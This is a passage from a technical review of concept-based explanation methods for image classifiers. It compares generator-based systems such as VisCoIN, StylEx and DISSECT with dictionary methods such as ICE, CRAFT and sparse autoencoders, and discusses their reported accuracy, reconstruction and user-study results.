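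On FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing pictures, VisCoIN used a β-VAE, a VAE with an adjustable penalty that encourages simpler latent codes. The β-VAE had 48 latent dimensions, and VisCoIN had 25 concepts, including the heel of an ankle boot and the gap between trouser legs. VisCoIN's accuracy was 88.06%, compared with 86.41% for FLINT, and their squared errors were nearly equal, at 0.029 and 0.031. An ordinary decoder can already draw a recognisable boot at this size, so a pretrained one adds little.

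A more accurate classifier doesn't necessarily have activations that are easier to turn back into an image. On the birds, switching to the larger ResNet101 left accuracy at 79.44% and slightly improved the pictures. A vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another, raised accuracy to 85.86%, less than a point below the transformer's own 86.66%, but LPIPS worsened to 0.582. In this version the concept network received activations from only the transformer's last layer, and Parekh and colleagues suggest that access to earlier layers would improve the pictures.

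### What each new subject requires

VisCoIN needs a generator that can produce the kind of image being classified. For faces, Parekh and colleagues could download one from the chip maker Nvidia, but for birds and cars they had to train their own. Training from scratch might have required showing the discriminator tens of millions of images, which can take several days on several graphics processors. They shortened this by starting from existing generators for related subjects, one trained on ImageNet for the birds and one trained on another car collection for the cars. Further training on a single graphics processor took 21 hours and 2 million images for the birds, and 18.5 hours and 1.8 million images for the cars. Those totals count repeats, since the bird collection has fewer than 12,000 photographs.

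These requirements are moderate, and one generator can work with many classifiers of the same subject, because its training uses neither class labels nor the classifier. But the training can need manual adjustment. With the default settings, the variety of viewpoints in the car generator's pictures collapsed 600,000 images into training. Parekh and colleagues fixed this by mirroring the training photographs less often. If they had missed the problem, the decoder couldn't have reproduced many of the cars, however good the concepts were.

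A generator can appear to work but have no latent vector that produces a particular feature, such as a thin ring around a bird's eye. A concept for the ring could still help to predict the species, because the prediction doesn't pass through the generator. But turning the concept up would leave the picture unchanged or change something else that the generator can draw. A viewer could easily conclude that the concept is meaningless or represents that other feature.

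VisCoIN handles 256-by-256-pixel photographs and up to 200 classes, but each experiment involves a single kind of subject. A classifier for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need a generator that can produce dogs, trucks and teapots from one latent space and change its images sensibly as one concept gets stronger. Parekh and colleagues built their bird generator from an ImageNet generator, but they didn't test VisCoIN on ImageNet itself.

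More classes also make the explanations harder to follow. When Parekh and colleagues kept only the four most active concepts for each image, accuracy was still 79.92% on the two classes of faces, but only 23.75% on the birds and 13.38% on the cars. With 64 concepts, it was 76.25% on the birds and 72.43% on the cars. A viewer who wants to see everything that mattered for a car's prediction may have to look at dozens of pairs of pictures.

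Finally, some concepts change two things at once. In the face experiments, turning up the concept for squinting eyes also added a beard. With ProgressiveGAN, a single concept controlled both a smile and long hair. The concept may respond to both features, or it may respond to only one and the generator adds the other because the two often appeared together in its training photographs. The decoded pictures look the same either way, but real photographs could help to tell the cases apart. If bearded men with wide-open eyes don't activate the squint concept, the beard probably came from the generator.

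### Related uses of generators since 2025

Some later systems use concepts to explain the generator itself instead of an image classifier. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) attach concepts to an existing GAN or diffusion model, with no classifier involved, so that people can understand and steer how it makes images. Their method needs few or no concept labels and no real photographs, and they report that it trains 4 to 15 times as fast as earlier methods.

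*ProDG* (2026) starts from a trained classifier and needs no real photographs. It generates pictures from the class names with a text-to-image generator, then adjusts the numerical form of the text until the pictures strongly activate one chosen concept in the classifier. This resembles FLINT's activation maximisation, but it changes the generator's input rather than individual pixels. The resulting picture represents the concept in general, whereas VisCoIN shows what the concept contributes to a particular photograph.

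GenCBM, introduced in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) for medical images, has the most similar design. It also uses StyleGAN with 14 latent vectors at 256 by 256 pixels, but reverses the order of the steps. An encoder first converts the image into latent vectors, and the system then predicts the concepts from them. No part of the picture comes from a support code that the concept predictor can't use. However, GenCBM learns its concepts from labels, and it can't explain an existing classifier because it doesn't use one. Its generator also continues to train with the encoder, so it isn't strictly fixed.

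Taking concepts from a generator's latent vectors didn't reduce accuracy. Fang and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of true cases found. On 3,611 skin images with seven signs of melanoma, the average F1 score was 63%, level with the best competing system. On 224,316 chest X-rays with 14 kinds of finding, it was 39%, the same as for an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

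GenCBM also has a more careful way to locate a concept in the picture. A large change to a concept tends to alter related features, and a small one may be barely visible. Fang and colleagues therefore generate pictures with the concept strengthened or weakened by different amounts. For each, they compute the absolute difference from the unchanged reconstruction and mark the 5% of pixels that changed most, ignoring very faint changes. They keep only the pixels marked in at least five of the pictures. Because the differences are absolute, darkening counts as much as brightening, which avoids the problem with black feathers.

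VisCoIN could use the same procedure by regenerating a photograph at several values of λ. This might remove a beard that appears only when the squint concept is greatly exaggerated, but not one that grows steadily along with the squint. The accuracy of the resulting maps is still uncertain. Fang and colleagues compare theirs with other methods' maps by eye, although their skin images come with human-marked regions that they could have used to calculate a score.

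## What is gained by training a new generator for each classifier?

VisCoIN's fixed generator can only show concepts it can already produce. Training a new generator for each classifier should remove this limit, but requires repeating the training each time. Three systems published between 2021 and 2024 trained the generator together with the concepts or used the classifier's output to guide it. This had a negligible benefit for photographs of faces, but explanations of retinal scans did not work without it.

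### A GAN in place of FLAEM's decoder

The most modest change came from Garg, Vemuri and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Advancing Ante Hoc Explainable Models through Generative Adversarial Networks*, who kept FLAEM's design but replaced its decoder with a GAN. The generator draws a picture from the concept activations and five or ten random numbers. In some versions it also receives the class label. Everything trains together on the loss

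L = αL_C + βL_R + γL_F + δL_G

The first three terms are FLAEM's classification, reconstruction and output fidelity losses. The GAN loss, L_G, is log D(x) + log(1 − D(x′)), where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that a picture is real. The discriminator is trained to raise this quantity and the generator to lower it.

The two-pixel images (1, 0) and (0, 1), which share the same concept activations, illustrate what L_G can add. Squared error is lowest for grey, at 0.5 per image, but no real image is grey, so a discriminator can easily reject it. The generator can avoid this by using its random numbers to choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its pictures are then sharp but wrong half the time, which doubles the average error to 1. The random numbers can make a picture more realistic but not more accurate, because they contain no information about the original.

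Garg and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These are the results for the version with the most accurate classifier, in percent:

| Dataset | FLAEM's classifier | GAN version's classifier | FLAEM, from concepts alone | GAN version, from concepts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.68 | 91.82 | 90.86 | 90.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.46 | 65.49 | 44.65 | 45.05 |

The gain on CIFAR-10 is probably noise. Garg and colleagues tried 21 combinations of GAN, discriminator and random input, and only two beat FLAEM's classifier. Predictions from the concepts alone were less accurate than FLAEM's in at least 20 of the 21, and the paper gives two different figures for the last.

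On CIFAR-100, all six combinations with the smaller discriminator beat FLAEM's classifier, while all six with the larger one did worse, by up to 6.4 points. Predictions from the concepts improved in eight of the 12 combinations, by at most 1.5 points. The figures are averages over five training runs, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied.

Garg and colleagues' system took 1.4 times as long to train as FLAEM. Although the system includes a GAN, they explain each concept with the five photographs that activate it most. One concept groups animals with antlers, and another groups white objects, including ships and cars. Their tables report only classification accuracy, so the experiments don't establish that the GAN produces better images than the decoder it replaced.

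### StylEx: training the generator around the classifier

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx, a system that explains a trained classifier with generated pictures. These pictures are counterfactuals, which are altered versions of a photograph that the classifier judges differently. For example, adding glasses to a face might lower the classifier's probability of "young".

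StylEx trains a StyleGAN2 generator and an encoder together. The encoder E turns a photograph x into a latent vector, and StylEx appends the classifier's output C(x). Linear layers convert the result into style coordinates, numbers that each adjust one part of the drawing process. The generator then draws the reconstruction x′. Earlier work on StyleGAN2 had found that changing one style coordinate often changes one recognisable property. Supplying C(x) makes it more likely that some of the coordinates vary with the classifier's decision.

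The loss has four parts:

L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

L_adv is a GAN loss, and L_reg is a regularisation term that StyleGAN2 already uses. L_rec adds up the absolute pixel differences between x and x′, their LPIPS distance, and the difference between their encodings E(x) and E(x′). The last part keeps the classifier's prediction the same on the reconstruction:

L_cls = KL(C(x′) ‖ C(x))

Suppose the classifier gives a leaf a 90% probability of being sick. L_cls is 1.76 if the reconstruction loses the leaf's spots and the probability falls to 10%, but only 0.002 if it keeps them and the probability is 88%. The spots may cover too few pixels for their absence to change the other loss terms much, but it increases L_cls sharply.

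VisCoIN has a similar penalty, but its training can adjust only the concepts and the translator. In StylEx, the penalty also changes the generator, which can learn to draw spots it would otherwise leave out.

### Searching for coordinates that change the decision

After training, AttFind searches for style coordinates that affect the classifier's output. To explain a class such as "old", it starts with images that the classifier assigns to other classes. It raises and lowers each coordinate in every image, regenerates the image, and records the change in the class's logit. Then it picks the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase. It skips any coordinate that raises the logit in both directions, because the effect is inconsistent.

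Before choosing the next coordinate, AttFind removes the images for which the chosen one had a large effect. Some invented changes in the logit for "old" show why:

| Coordinate | Face 1 | Face 2 | Face 3 | Face 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds glasses | 3 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Adds thick-framed glasses | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Turns hair grey | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

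The two coordinates with the highest averages both relate to glasses. AttFind picks the first coordinate and, if the threshold is 1, removes faces 1 and 2. On the remaining faces, grey hair averages 1.5 and thick frames 0.1, so AttFind picks grey hair next.

For a single photograph, StylEx can show the coordinates with the largest individual effects. It can also combine coordinates, adding the most effective one at each step until the decision flips. In one example, three changes to a leaf each had a small effect, but together they changed the classifier's decision from "sick" to "healthy".

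Lang and colleagues applied StylEx to seven classifiers, six of which appear in the table. For 1,000 randomly chosen images, they measured how often changing up to ten coordinates flipped the decision. They compared StylEx with a standard StyleGAN2, trained without the classifier, and searched its coordinates in two ways: with AttFind and with an earlier method by Wu and colleagues. All figures are in percent:

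| Classifier | Standard generator, Wu's method | Standard generator, AttFind | StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8 | 18.9 | 66.7 |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6 | 58.2 | 91.2 |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0 | 15.7 | 25.0 |
| Perceived age | 16.9 | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| Perceived gender | 14.3 | 82.7 | 83.2 |

The difference between the last two columns is the benefit of training the generator with the classifier. On faces it is less than one percentage point, because a standard generator already draws glasses, hair and eyebrows. The retinal classifier looks for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling near the centre of the retina whose signs are small. The standard generator drew only retinas that the classifier classified as healthy, so no coordinate could show the disease. A fixed generator like VisCoIN's could fail in the same way on such images.

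The comparison doesn't show which part of the training caused the difference, because Lang and colleagues removed the classifier's output and the L_cls term together. Cats and dogs also differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates was rarely enough to flip the classifier's decision. With 40, StylEx flipped 94% of these decisions, but 40 changes are a lot for a person to follow.

The seventh classifier sorts the CUB photographs into 200 bird species. Lang and colleagues show coordinates for the Brewer's blackbird that match attributes from the dataset's list, but they don't give a flip rate for the birds, so it is unclear how well the method works with many classes.

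### Whether people recognised the changes

Lang and colleagues ran two user studies. In the first, each participant saw two animations of the same coordinate changing, then chose which of two further animations showed that coordinate. Guessing would be right half the time. With the top six coordinates for each classifier, people chose correctly 96% of the time for perceived gender, compared with 78.3% for Wu's method. The figures were 98.3% and 85% for perceived age, 93.3% and 65% for cats and dogs, and 91.6% and 91% for leaves.

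For leaves, people identified the changes from Wu's method 91% of the time, but those changes flipped only 14.6% of the classifier's decisions, so a change can be easy to recognise and still rarely affect the decision. The study also didn't include a standard generator searched with AttFind, so it doesn't show whether training the generator with the classifier made the changes easier to recognise.

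In the second study, other participants described each change in one to four words. For all but one of StylEx's coordinates, all the descriptions shared a word, compared with fewer than half of the coordinates from Wu's method. For example, everyone wrote "glasses" for StylEx's top coordinate for the age classifier. The study covered only faces, cats and dogs, for which people have everyday words, so it doesn't show whether doctors would agree about changes to a retina.

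### DISSECT: several routes to a different decision

StylEx trains a generator first and then searches it for concepts. *DISSECT* (Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead fixes the number of concepts, K, in advance and trains the generator to produce all of them. Each concept is a series of images, called a concept traversal, in which one change grows stronger while the classifier's probability rises from near 0 to near 1.

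The generator G receives a photograph x, a target probability α and the number k of a concept. It has to alter the photograph so that the classifier f outputs α. Five losses shape the result:

- The GAN loss rewards realistic pictures.
- The classifier loss is a cross-entropy between α and the classifier's actual output for the altered picture.
- The reconstruction loss applies when α equals the original probability f(x). No change is needed then, so G should return the original photograph.
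- The cycle loss starts from an altered picture and sets the target back to f(x). The result should again match the original.
- The disentangling loss makes the K concepts different from one another.

For the disentangling loss, Ghandeharioun and colleagues train another network, R, to predict from a picture before and after a change which concept produced the change. If there are two concepts and both turn the hair blond, R can do no better than give each a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69 per prediction. If one concept adds blond hair and the other a fringe, the loss can fall almost to 0. G and R are both trained to lower this loss, which pushes G to make the changes different. This needs no concept labels, because the k given to G serves as the correct answer.

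The researchers tested DISSECT on three classifiers whose correct explanations they had arranged in advance. The first accepted a computer-drawn scene if the object was red or the floor was cyan, and DISSECT found a separate concept for each condition. The second sorted artificial skin images into melanoma and benign. DISSECT's five concepts included uneven colour, jagged borders and asymmetry, which defined melanoma in these images. They also included surgical markings, which only tended to accompany it. The third detected smiles, but every smiling person in its training photographs had blond hair or a fringe. DISSECT found both biases.

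In both the scenes and the faces, the system found one concept twice when trained without the disentangling loss. To measure this, Ghandeharioun and colleagues trained a new network to guess the concept from pairs of pictures. On the faces, its accuracy was 18.7% without the loss and 95.0% with it. The concepts influenced the classifier about as strongly in both versions, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.84 between the target and actual probabilities.

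These are encouraging results, but in each test K suited the answer that the researchers had planted. Someone examining an unfamiliar classifier wouldn't know what to choose. Nor did they run a user study, and the distinctness score rewards almost exactly what R was trained to do. Their own tests on the faces show how misleading that score can be:

| Weight of the disentangling loss | Distinctness (%) | Correlation of target and actual probability | Accuracy at detecting generated pictures (%) |
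|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.7 | 0.86 | 49.3 |
| 0.1 | 82.3 | 0.87 | 49.6 |
| 2 | 95.0 | 0.84 | 49.2 |
| 10 | 96.0 | 0.04 | 98.3 |
| 100 | 96.3 | 0.21 | 99.7 |

In the last column, 50% means that a network trained to spot generated pictures could only guess. At a weight of 10, the concepts remain just as distinct, but the pictures are obviously artificial and barely follow the target probability. A generator could get a high distinctness score by adding a different meaningless stain for each concept.

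### Changing the output is different from reading a hidden layer

VisCoIN computes its concepts from the classifier's hidden layers. StylEx and DISSECT treat the classifier as a function from pictures to probabilities and never use its hidden layers as inputs. Training adjusts their generators according to how those probabilities change as the generated pictures change.

Two classifiers could give identical probabilities for every possible picture but compute them in different ways. With the same training images and random choices, StylEx and DISSECT would each produce the same explanation for both classifiers. A concept dictionary learned from hidden activations could differ between the two.

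A change that affects the output therefore needn't match any single quantity inside the classifier. For instance, a classifier might have one hidden feature for dark areas around the eyes. StylEx could find two coordinates that affect it, one for glasses and one for eye makeup. One coordinate can also affect several hidden features.

In DISSECT's test with the coloured scenes, for example, the classifier would reject a scene with both a red object and a cyan floor only if both colours changed. DISSECT's first concept made the object dark orange and the floor lime, and its second made the object violet and the floor magenta. Both concepts change the decision, but neither represents a single visual property.

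StylEx also can't divide a score among its concepts with a weighted sum, as dictionary methods can. It can show that adding glasses lowers the probability of "young" for a particular face, but not how much of the original score its ten coordinates explain together.

StylEx, though, shows more directly what would change a classifier's decision. It changes the picture and measures the original classifier's response, whereas VisCoIN's importance scores describe its new predictor g. StylEx can also add glasses to a face that has none, while VisCoIN can't display an inactive concept.

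### The price of joint training

StylEx and DISSECT have to repeat the GAN training for each classifier, while VisCoIN does not. Training and evaluating all the models in the DISSECT paper, including the competing ones, took about 1,000 hours on graphics processors, even though the images were smaller than VisCoIN's (64 by 64 pixels for the skin images).

StylEx's search adds more computation. With 500 images and 5,000 coordinates, for example, moving each coordinate in both directions means generating and classifying 5 million pictures. In *[Re] Explaining in Style* (2022), van de Geijn, Kyriacou and colleagues found StylEx difficult to reproduce because of its computing time and gaps in the published description. A second replication, also titled *[Re] Explaining in Style*, had to rebuild the training procedure because the original code for it was missing.

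Joint training also makes it easier for the generator to exploit the classifier's weaknesses. Image classifiers can change their decisions in response to faint patterns that people don't notice. A generator trained to preserve or change the classifier's output could learn to add such a pattern instead of drawing a visible lesion. The GAN loss discourages this, and the user studies suggest that StylEx's main changes are visible. But a visible change could still be accompanied by a hidden pattern. A fixed generator is less able to add such patterns because its weights can't adapt to the classifier.

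StylEx was nevertheless used in medicine, where its advantage over a standard generator had been largest. According to the review *Generative AI in clinical (2020–2025)*, Lang and colleagues applied it in 2024 to chest X-rays and to photographs of the retina and outer eye. They used the changes it found to suggest how a person's appearance in these images might be linked to their health. The review notes that the method wasn't designed to establish causes.

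### Later alternatives

*Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) removed the need to train a generator. Its system, DiffEx, uses a vision-language model, which processes both pictures and text, to list properties relevant to the subject. The list places subtypes under broader properties, such as "goatee" under "beard". An existing diffusion model edits each property into a set of photographs, and DiffEx measures the classifier's average score on them. DiffEx keeps the most influential properties and tests their subtypes, keeping a subtype only if it raises the score further.

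Training a new generator for each classifier makes it possible to study whole scenes, which are difficult for a GAN trained on one kind of object. One classifier rated a place as more rural when the image showed a tractor or a dirt road. Another was more likely to label an animal a dog if the animal wore a collar, perhaps because collars were more common on the dogs in its training photographs.

But DiffEx can find only the properties on its vision-language model's list, whereas StylEx can find ones that nobody thought to name. This matters most in specialised fields where the list may be incomplete. DiffEx's edits can also change properties other than the intended one. When 50 people rated how well the edits isolated the intended property, on a scale from one to five, the averages were about 3.2 for both birds and faces.

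In a second study, 35 people looked at edited pictures of birds and chose the changed property from four options. They were right 88.4% of the time with DiffEx and 76.5% with StylEx. But only the DiffEx pictures came with the property's name, so the study can't show which system made clearer changes.

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) goes further by leaving out the classifier. It also uses StyleGAN2, but trains it to separate what two collections of medical images, such as those of healthy people and patients, have in common from what is specific to each. Swapping only the specific part turns a healthy image into a diseased one. He and Gori argue that methods guided by a classifier inherit its biases, including its reliance on misleading shortcuts. That is a drawback for learning what a disease looks like, but for someone checking a classifier, those shortcuts are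 among the main things an explanation should reveal.

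## Can concepts be learned from activations first and decoded into images later?

VisCoIN, StylEx and DISSECT all generate images during training. In a two-stage approach, researchers first learn a concept dictionary by reconstructing the activations of a fixed network, and then look for a separate way to turn the concepts into images. During the first stage, the concepts don't have to account for individual pixels, a requirement that made reconstruction so hard on large, varied photographs.

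In the second stage, many researchers just show the image patches that activate a concept most. Generating new images requires another network, usually a diffusion model.

### Factorising a table of activations

ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations, 2021) and CRAFT (Concept Recursive Activation Factorization, 2023) learn concepts with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller ones.

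In the version of ICE that Kůr and colleagues work through, the user picks a class and runs n images of it through the classifier as far as the last feature maps. Each image has S positions with d activations each. Stacking them all gives a table Z with nS rows and d columns. ICE then looks for two tables, V and U, that minimise

‖Z − VU‖²

with no negative entries in either. Each of the K rows of U is a concept, stored as a direction in activation space. Each row of V contains the amounts of the K concepts at one position.

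Take an invented image with three positions, three activations at each position, and two concepts, u₁ = (2, 1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1, 3):

| Position | Activations | Amount of concept 1 | Amount of concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |

At position 3, for example, 1 × (2, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 3) = (2, 2, 3). The middle activation is 2 at every position because both concepts contribute to it. Someone inspecting that activation alone couldn't tell which concept was present.

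Requiring non-negative numbers helps prevent the mixing that FLAEM's loss allows. Replacing the two concepts with their sum and difference would give (2, 2, 3) and (2, 0, −3), but the second contains a negative number. In this example, no other pair of non-negative directions fits exactly, apart from changes of scale and order, because position 1 contains only concept 1 and position 2 contains only concept 2. If every position contained some of both, several dictionaries could fit equally well.

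ICE can also divide a class score among the concepts. The classifier averages each activation over the positions in the last feature maps, then computes a weighted sum of the averages. Suppose the weights for a class are (1, −1, 1). Concept 1 has a weight of 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, and concept 2 has a weight of 0 − 1 + 3 = 2. Both concepts have an average amount of 1, so they contribute 1 and 2, for a score of 3. The original activations average 2, 2 and 3, which gives the same score, 2 − 2 + 3 = 3.

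ICE shows a concept by marking the positions where its amount is high and selecting the images where its average amount is highest. CRAFT uses the same factorisation but stores one amount per concept for each activation vector, whereas ICE stores a map of each concept's amounts across the whole image.

ICE handles one class at a time, so covering all of ImageNet would take 1,000 factorisations. If it found stripes for both tigers and zebras, the stripes would be two unlinked concepts in separate dictionaries.

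### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder can learn one dictionary for every class. For an activation vector a at one position, it computes

c = ReLU(Ea + b),  â = Dc + b′

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector c contains the K concept activations, and each column of D is the direction of one concept. E, D, b and b′ are learned. K is usually many times larger than the number of activations in a. The training loss is

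L = ‖a − â‖² + λ(c₁ + … + c_K)

where the first term is the reconstruction loss and the second is the sparsity penalty.

With so many concepts available, a good reconstruction alone is little evidence that the concepts are meaningful, because the network could copy every activation by assigning it two concepts, one for positive values and one for negative values. The sparsity penalty raises the training loss when the network uses many concepts at once.

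The penalty removes faint concepts and slightly lowers the activations of strong ones. Suppose a vector contains one concept with strength s, and the concept's direction has length 1. The loss for an activation c is (s − c)² + λc, which is smallest at c = s − λ/2, or at zero if that would be negative. With λ = 1, a concept of strength 5 gets an activation of 4.5, while one of strength 0.4 gets 0.

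Training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving every concept activation and doubling the length of every direction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by resetting every direction to length 1 after each training step.

### What the completeness guarantees cover

The framework that Kůr and colleagues published in September 2026 treats the sparse autoencoder and ICE each as an encoder and a decoder in activation space. The sparse autoencoder's encoder is a single layer with ReLU. ICE's encoder searches for the non-negative amounts that best rebuild a new image's activations, with U fixed. Both decoders add up concept directions, and the sparse autoencoder's decoder also adds a constant.

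Their bound on the fidelity error, mentioned at the start of the report, is part of a longer chain:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The completeness error is the typical gap between the original prediction and that of the best possible predictor that uses only the concepts. It can't exceed the fidelity error, because decoding the concepts and running the rest of the classifier is one way to predict from the concepts.

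For ICE, L is the length of the weight vector divided by the square root of the number of positions. In the example above, it is √3/√3 = 1. Suppose the decoder gets one activation at one position wrong by 0.6. The bound on the change in the class score is then 0.6, but the score changes by only 0.2 because the activations are averaged over three positions. If the same activation is also wrong by −0.6 at another position, the two errors cancel and the score doesn't change.

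Kůr and colleagues found the bound similarly loose for a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They fitted five kinds of encoder and decoder with 5, 25 or 50 concepts. Just before the final layer, the actual fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound, and at the last feature maps it was about a tenth. Training new predictors on the concepts reduced the error by at most about 9%, so the classifier's own final layer was already close to the best predictor they could find.

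A second guarantee covers the concepts' contributions to a class score. If the decoder and the rest of the classifier are both linear, apart from constants, the contributions add up exactly to the score computed from the rebuilt activations. With a nonlinear decoder, the guarantee still held in tests, but the permitted error was hundreds of times larger than the actual error, so the guarantee is of little practical use for such decoders.

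Neither guarantee ensures that a person can understand the concepts. A dictionary that made each of the ResNet's 2,048 final activations a separate concept would have no reconstruction error and would satisfy both guarantees, but its concepts would be as hard to understand as the original activations. The errors are also averaged over many images, so the classifier can still assign some images a different class when it uses their rebuilt activations. Kůr and colleagues state that meaning has to be evaluated separately.

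### Dictionaries for general-purpose vision networks

Much of the work on sparse autoencoders for images studies general-purpose networks, which turn images into activations for other systems to use. Stevens and colleagues, for example, studied CLIP, which learns to match photographs with captions, and DINOv2, which learns from photographs alone. Neither network is a classifier. Because both are vision transformers, each image patch has its own activation vector.

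For each network, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on 100 million patch vectors from ImageNet. The CLIP dictionary has 24,576 concepts, and each patch vector has 768 activations. One CLIP concept responds to crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The nearest DINOv2 concept didn't respond reliably to the same pictures, and the researchers suggest that CLIP learned to group them from captions.

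They also changed concepts to see what happened to predictions. The sparse autoencoder doesn't rebuild activations perfectly, so replacing a with the decoder's output would mix the intended change with reconstruction errors. Stevens and colleagues therefore calculate the error, a − â, and add it back after the edit. If c′ is the edited set of concept activations, the constant and the errors cancel, leaving

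a′ = a + D(c′ − c)

Reducing one concept from 3 to 0, for instance, subtracts three times its direction and changes nothing else.

The researchers trained a single layer of weights to identify the 200 CUB bird species from CLIP's output, with 79.9% accuracy. When they suppressed a concept for blue feathers in a photograph of a blue jay, the prediction changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a yellow-feather concept changed the prediction for another photograph from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. These examples are persuasive, but the researchers found them by exploring images by hand and give no success rate for a whole test set.

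In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) later measured how often the concepts match categories that people already use. They worked with DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2 that also learns without labels and isn't a classifier. They learned 16,384 concepts from ImageNet, then used ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which people have outlined 150 kinds of object. For each kind, they chose the concept that matched best on the training images and tested it on other images.

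The researchers compared ordinary sparse autoencoders with k-means, which assigns each vector to one cluster, and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation. They also tried a Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, which is trained to rebuild the activations from shortened versions of its dictionary. This encourages the earliest entries to capture general properties.

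| Method | Reconstruction error | Average precision | Object kinds found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.619 | 0.031 | 2.6 |
| PCA | 0.352 | 0.093 | 7.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.460 | 0.313 | 41.7 |
| Matryoshka sparse autoencoder | 0.702 | 0.319 | 45.0 |

An average precision of 1 would mean the concept ranked every patch of the object above all other patches. The last column counts the kinds of object for which average precision was at least 0.3, a fairly lenient standard.

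PCA rebuilt the activations most accurately, so it would have the tightest completeness guarantee, but it found only about a sixth as many kinds of object as the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder. The comparison somewhat favours the sparse autoencoders, which had 16,384 candidates for each match to PCA's 256. Still, it is good evidence that accurate reconstruction doesn't make concepts recognisable.

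On photographs of fish, the Matryoshka version found nine of ten labelled body parts. Parts that covered fewer patches were harder to find. This could make fine-grained classifiers harder to explain, since the small details that separate two species may cover very few patches.

Neither study decodes concepts into pixels. Both show a concept by marking the patches that activate it in existing photographs.

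### An ordinary classifier

*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) applied the first stage to an ordinary classifier, a ConvNeXt-Tiny that assigns photographs of aircraft to 70 families with 92.2% accuracy. The classifier's last feature maps have 49 positions with 768 activations each. A sparse autoencoder learned 8,192 concepts from them and explained 99.78% of the variation in the test activations. Sharma doesn't report how many concepts were active at once, so it is hard to judge how much of the 99.78% came from using many at once.

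Some of the concepts matched aircraft parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings. The matches were approximate. For example, one landing-gear concept also responded to engines, and all 50 of its strongest patches came from Boeing 737s.

Sharma tested eight hand-picked concepts on the 50 patches that activated each one most. Blurring the patch and its neighbours changed the predicted class 22.0% of the time, compared with 4.5% for a random region of the same image. But when Sharma left the image unchanged and set the concept to zero at all 49 positions, the prediction never changed. The score for the correct class fell by 0.098 on average, compared with 4.503 after blurring.

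Sharma concludes that the classifier spreads its evidence over many concepts and positions. The two tests also remove very different amounts of information. Blurring a three-by-three block affects up to 18% of the positions and damages everything visible there, while zeroing a concept removes a single direction. With 8,192 concepts, some of the remaining ones may contain nearly the same information as the one removed. Deleting groups of related concepts, which Sharma suggests as a next step, would help test this.

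Like the two studies of general-purpose networks, this one shows concepts only as image patches. The patches have the same drawback as FLINT's sandal photographs, because a single patch can contain several features, such as landing gear, part of an engine and some fuselage. A generator could help to separate these features.

### From an edited embedding to a picture

CLIP makes this second stage unusually easy. It summarises each image as a single vector, called an embedding, and other researchers have already trained diffusion models to generate pictures from these embeddings. At each step, the diffusion model receives the embedding and the noisy picture, and removes noise in a way that fits both.

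To display a concept, a researcher encodes a photograph's CLIP embedding with a sparse autoencoder and changes one concept activation. The autoencoder's decoder turns the result back into an embedding, and the researcher adds the original reconstruction error before passing the edited embedding to the diffusion model. VisCoIN needed a trained translator to turn concepts into its generator's input, but this diffusion model accepts the edited CLIP embedding directly. The diffusion model's random starting noise also affects the picture, so a careful comparison uses the same noise before and after the edit.

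A 2024 experiment tried this with the diffusion model Kandinsky 2.2. Its sparse autoencoder had 163,840 concepts and was trained on the embeddings of 1.4 million ImageNet images. About 58,000 of the concepts were ever active, including ones for dog breeds, times of day, and the number of objects in the picture. The autoencoder explained only 88% of the variation in the embeddings and lost some of the images' style, so adding the reconstruction error back improved picture quality.

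For each concept, the experiment also produced a reference picture by applying the concept to a standard template. A reviewer judged that 88% of 200 sampled pictures clearly showed the intended change. A language model then wrote labels from the reference pictures and the photographs that most strongly activated each concept, and the reviewer rated 63% of 200 sampled labels as good or great.

These results are encouraging for such a large dictionary, but they depend on one person's ratings. The reference pictures also used an activation 7.5 times the highest found in the dataset, so they show an extreme version of each concept. Some concepts, including ones for text and compression artefacts, barely changed the template even at that strength.

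In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues tested the same kind of system with two automatic scores. They used CLIP with a version of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a dictionary of 65,536 concepts. One score measured how well each concept's activations matched a word or phrase from a list. The other measured steerability, or how well turning up the concept changed the generated picture as intended.

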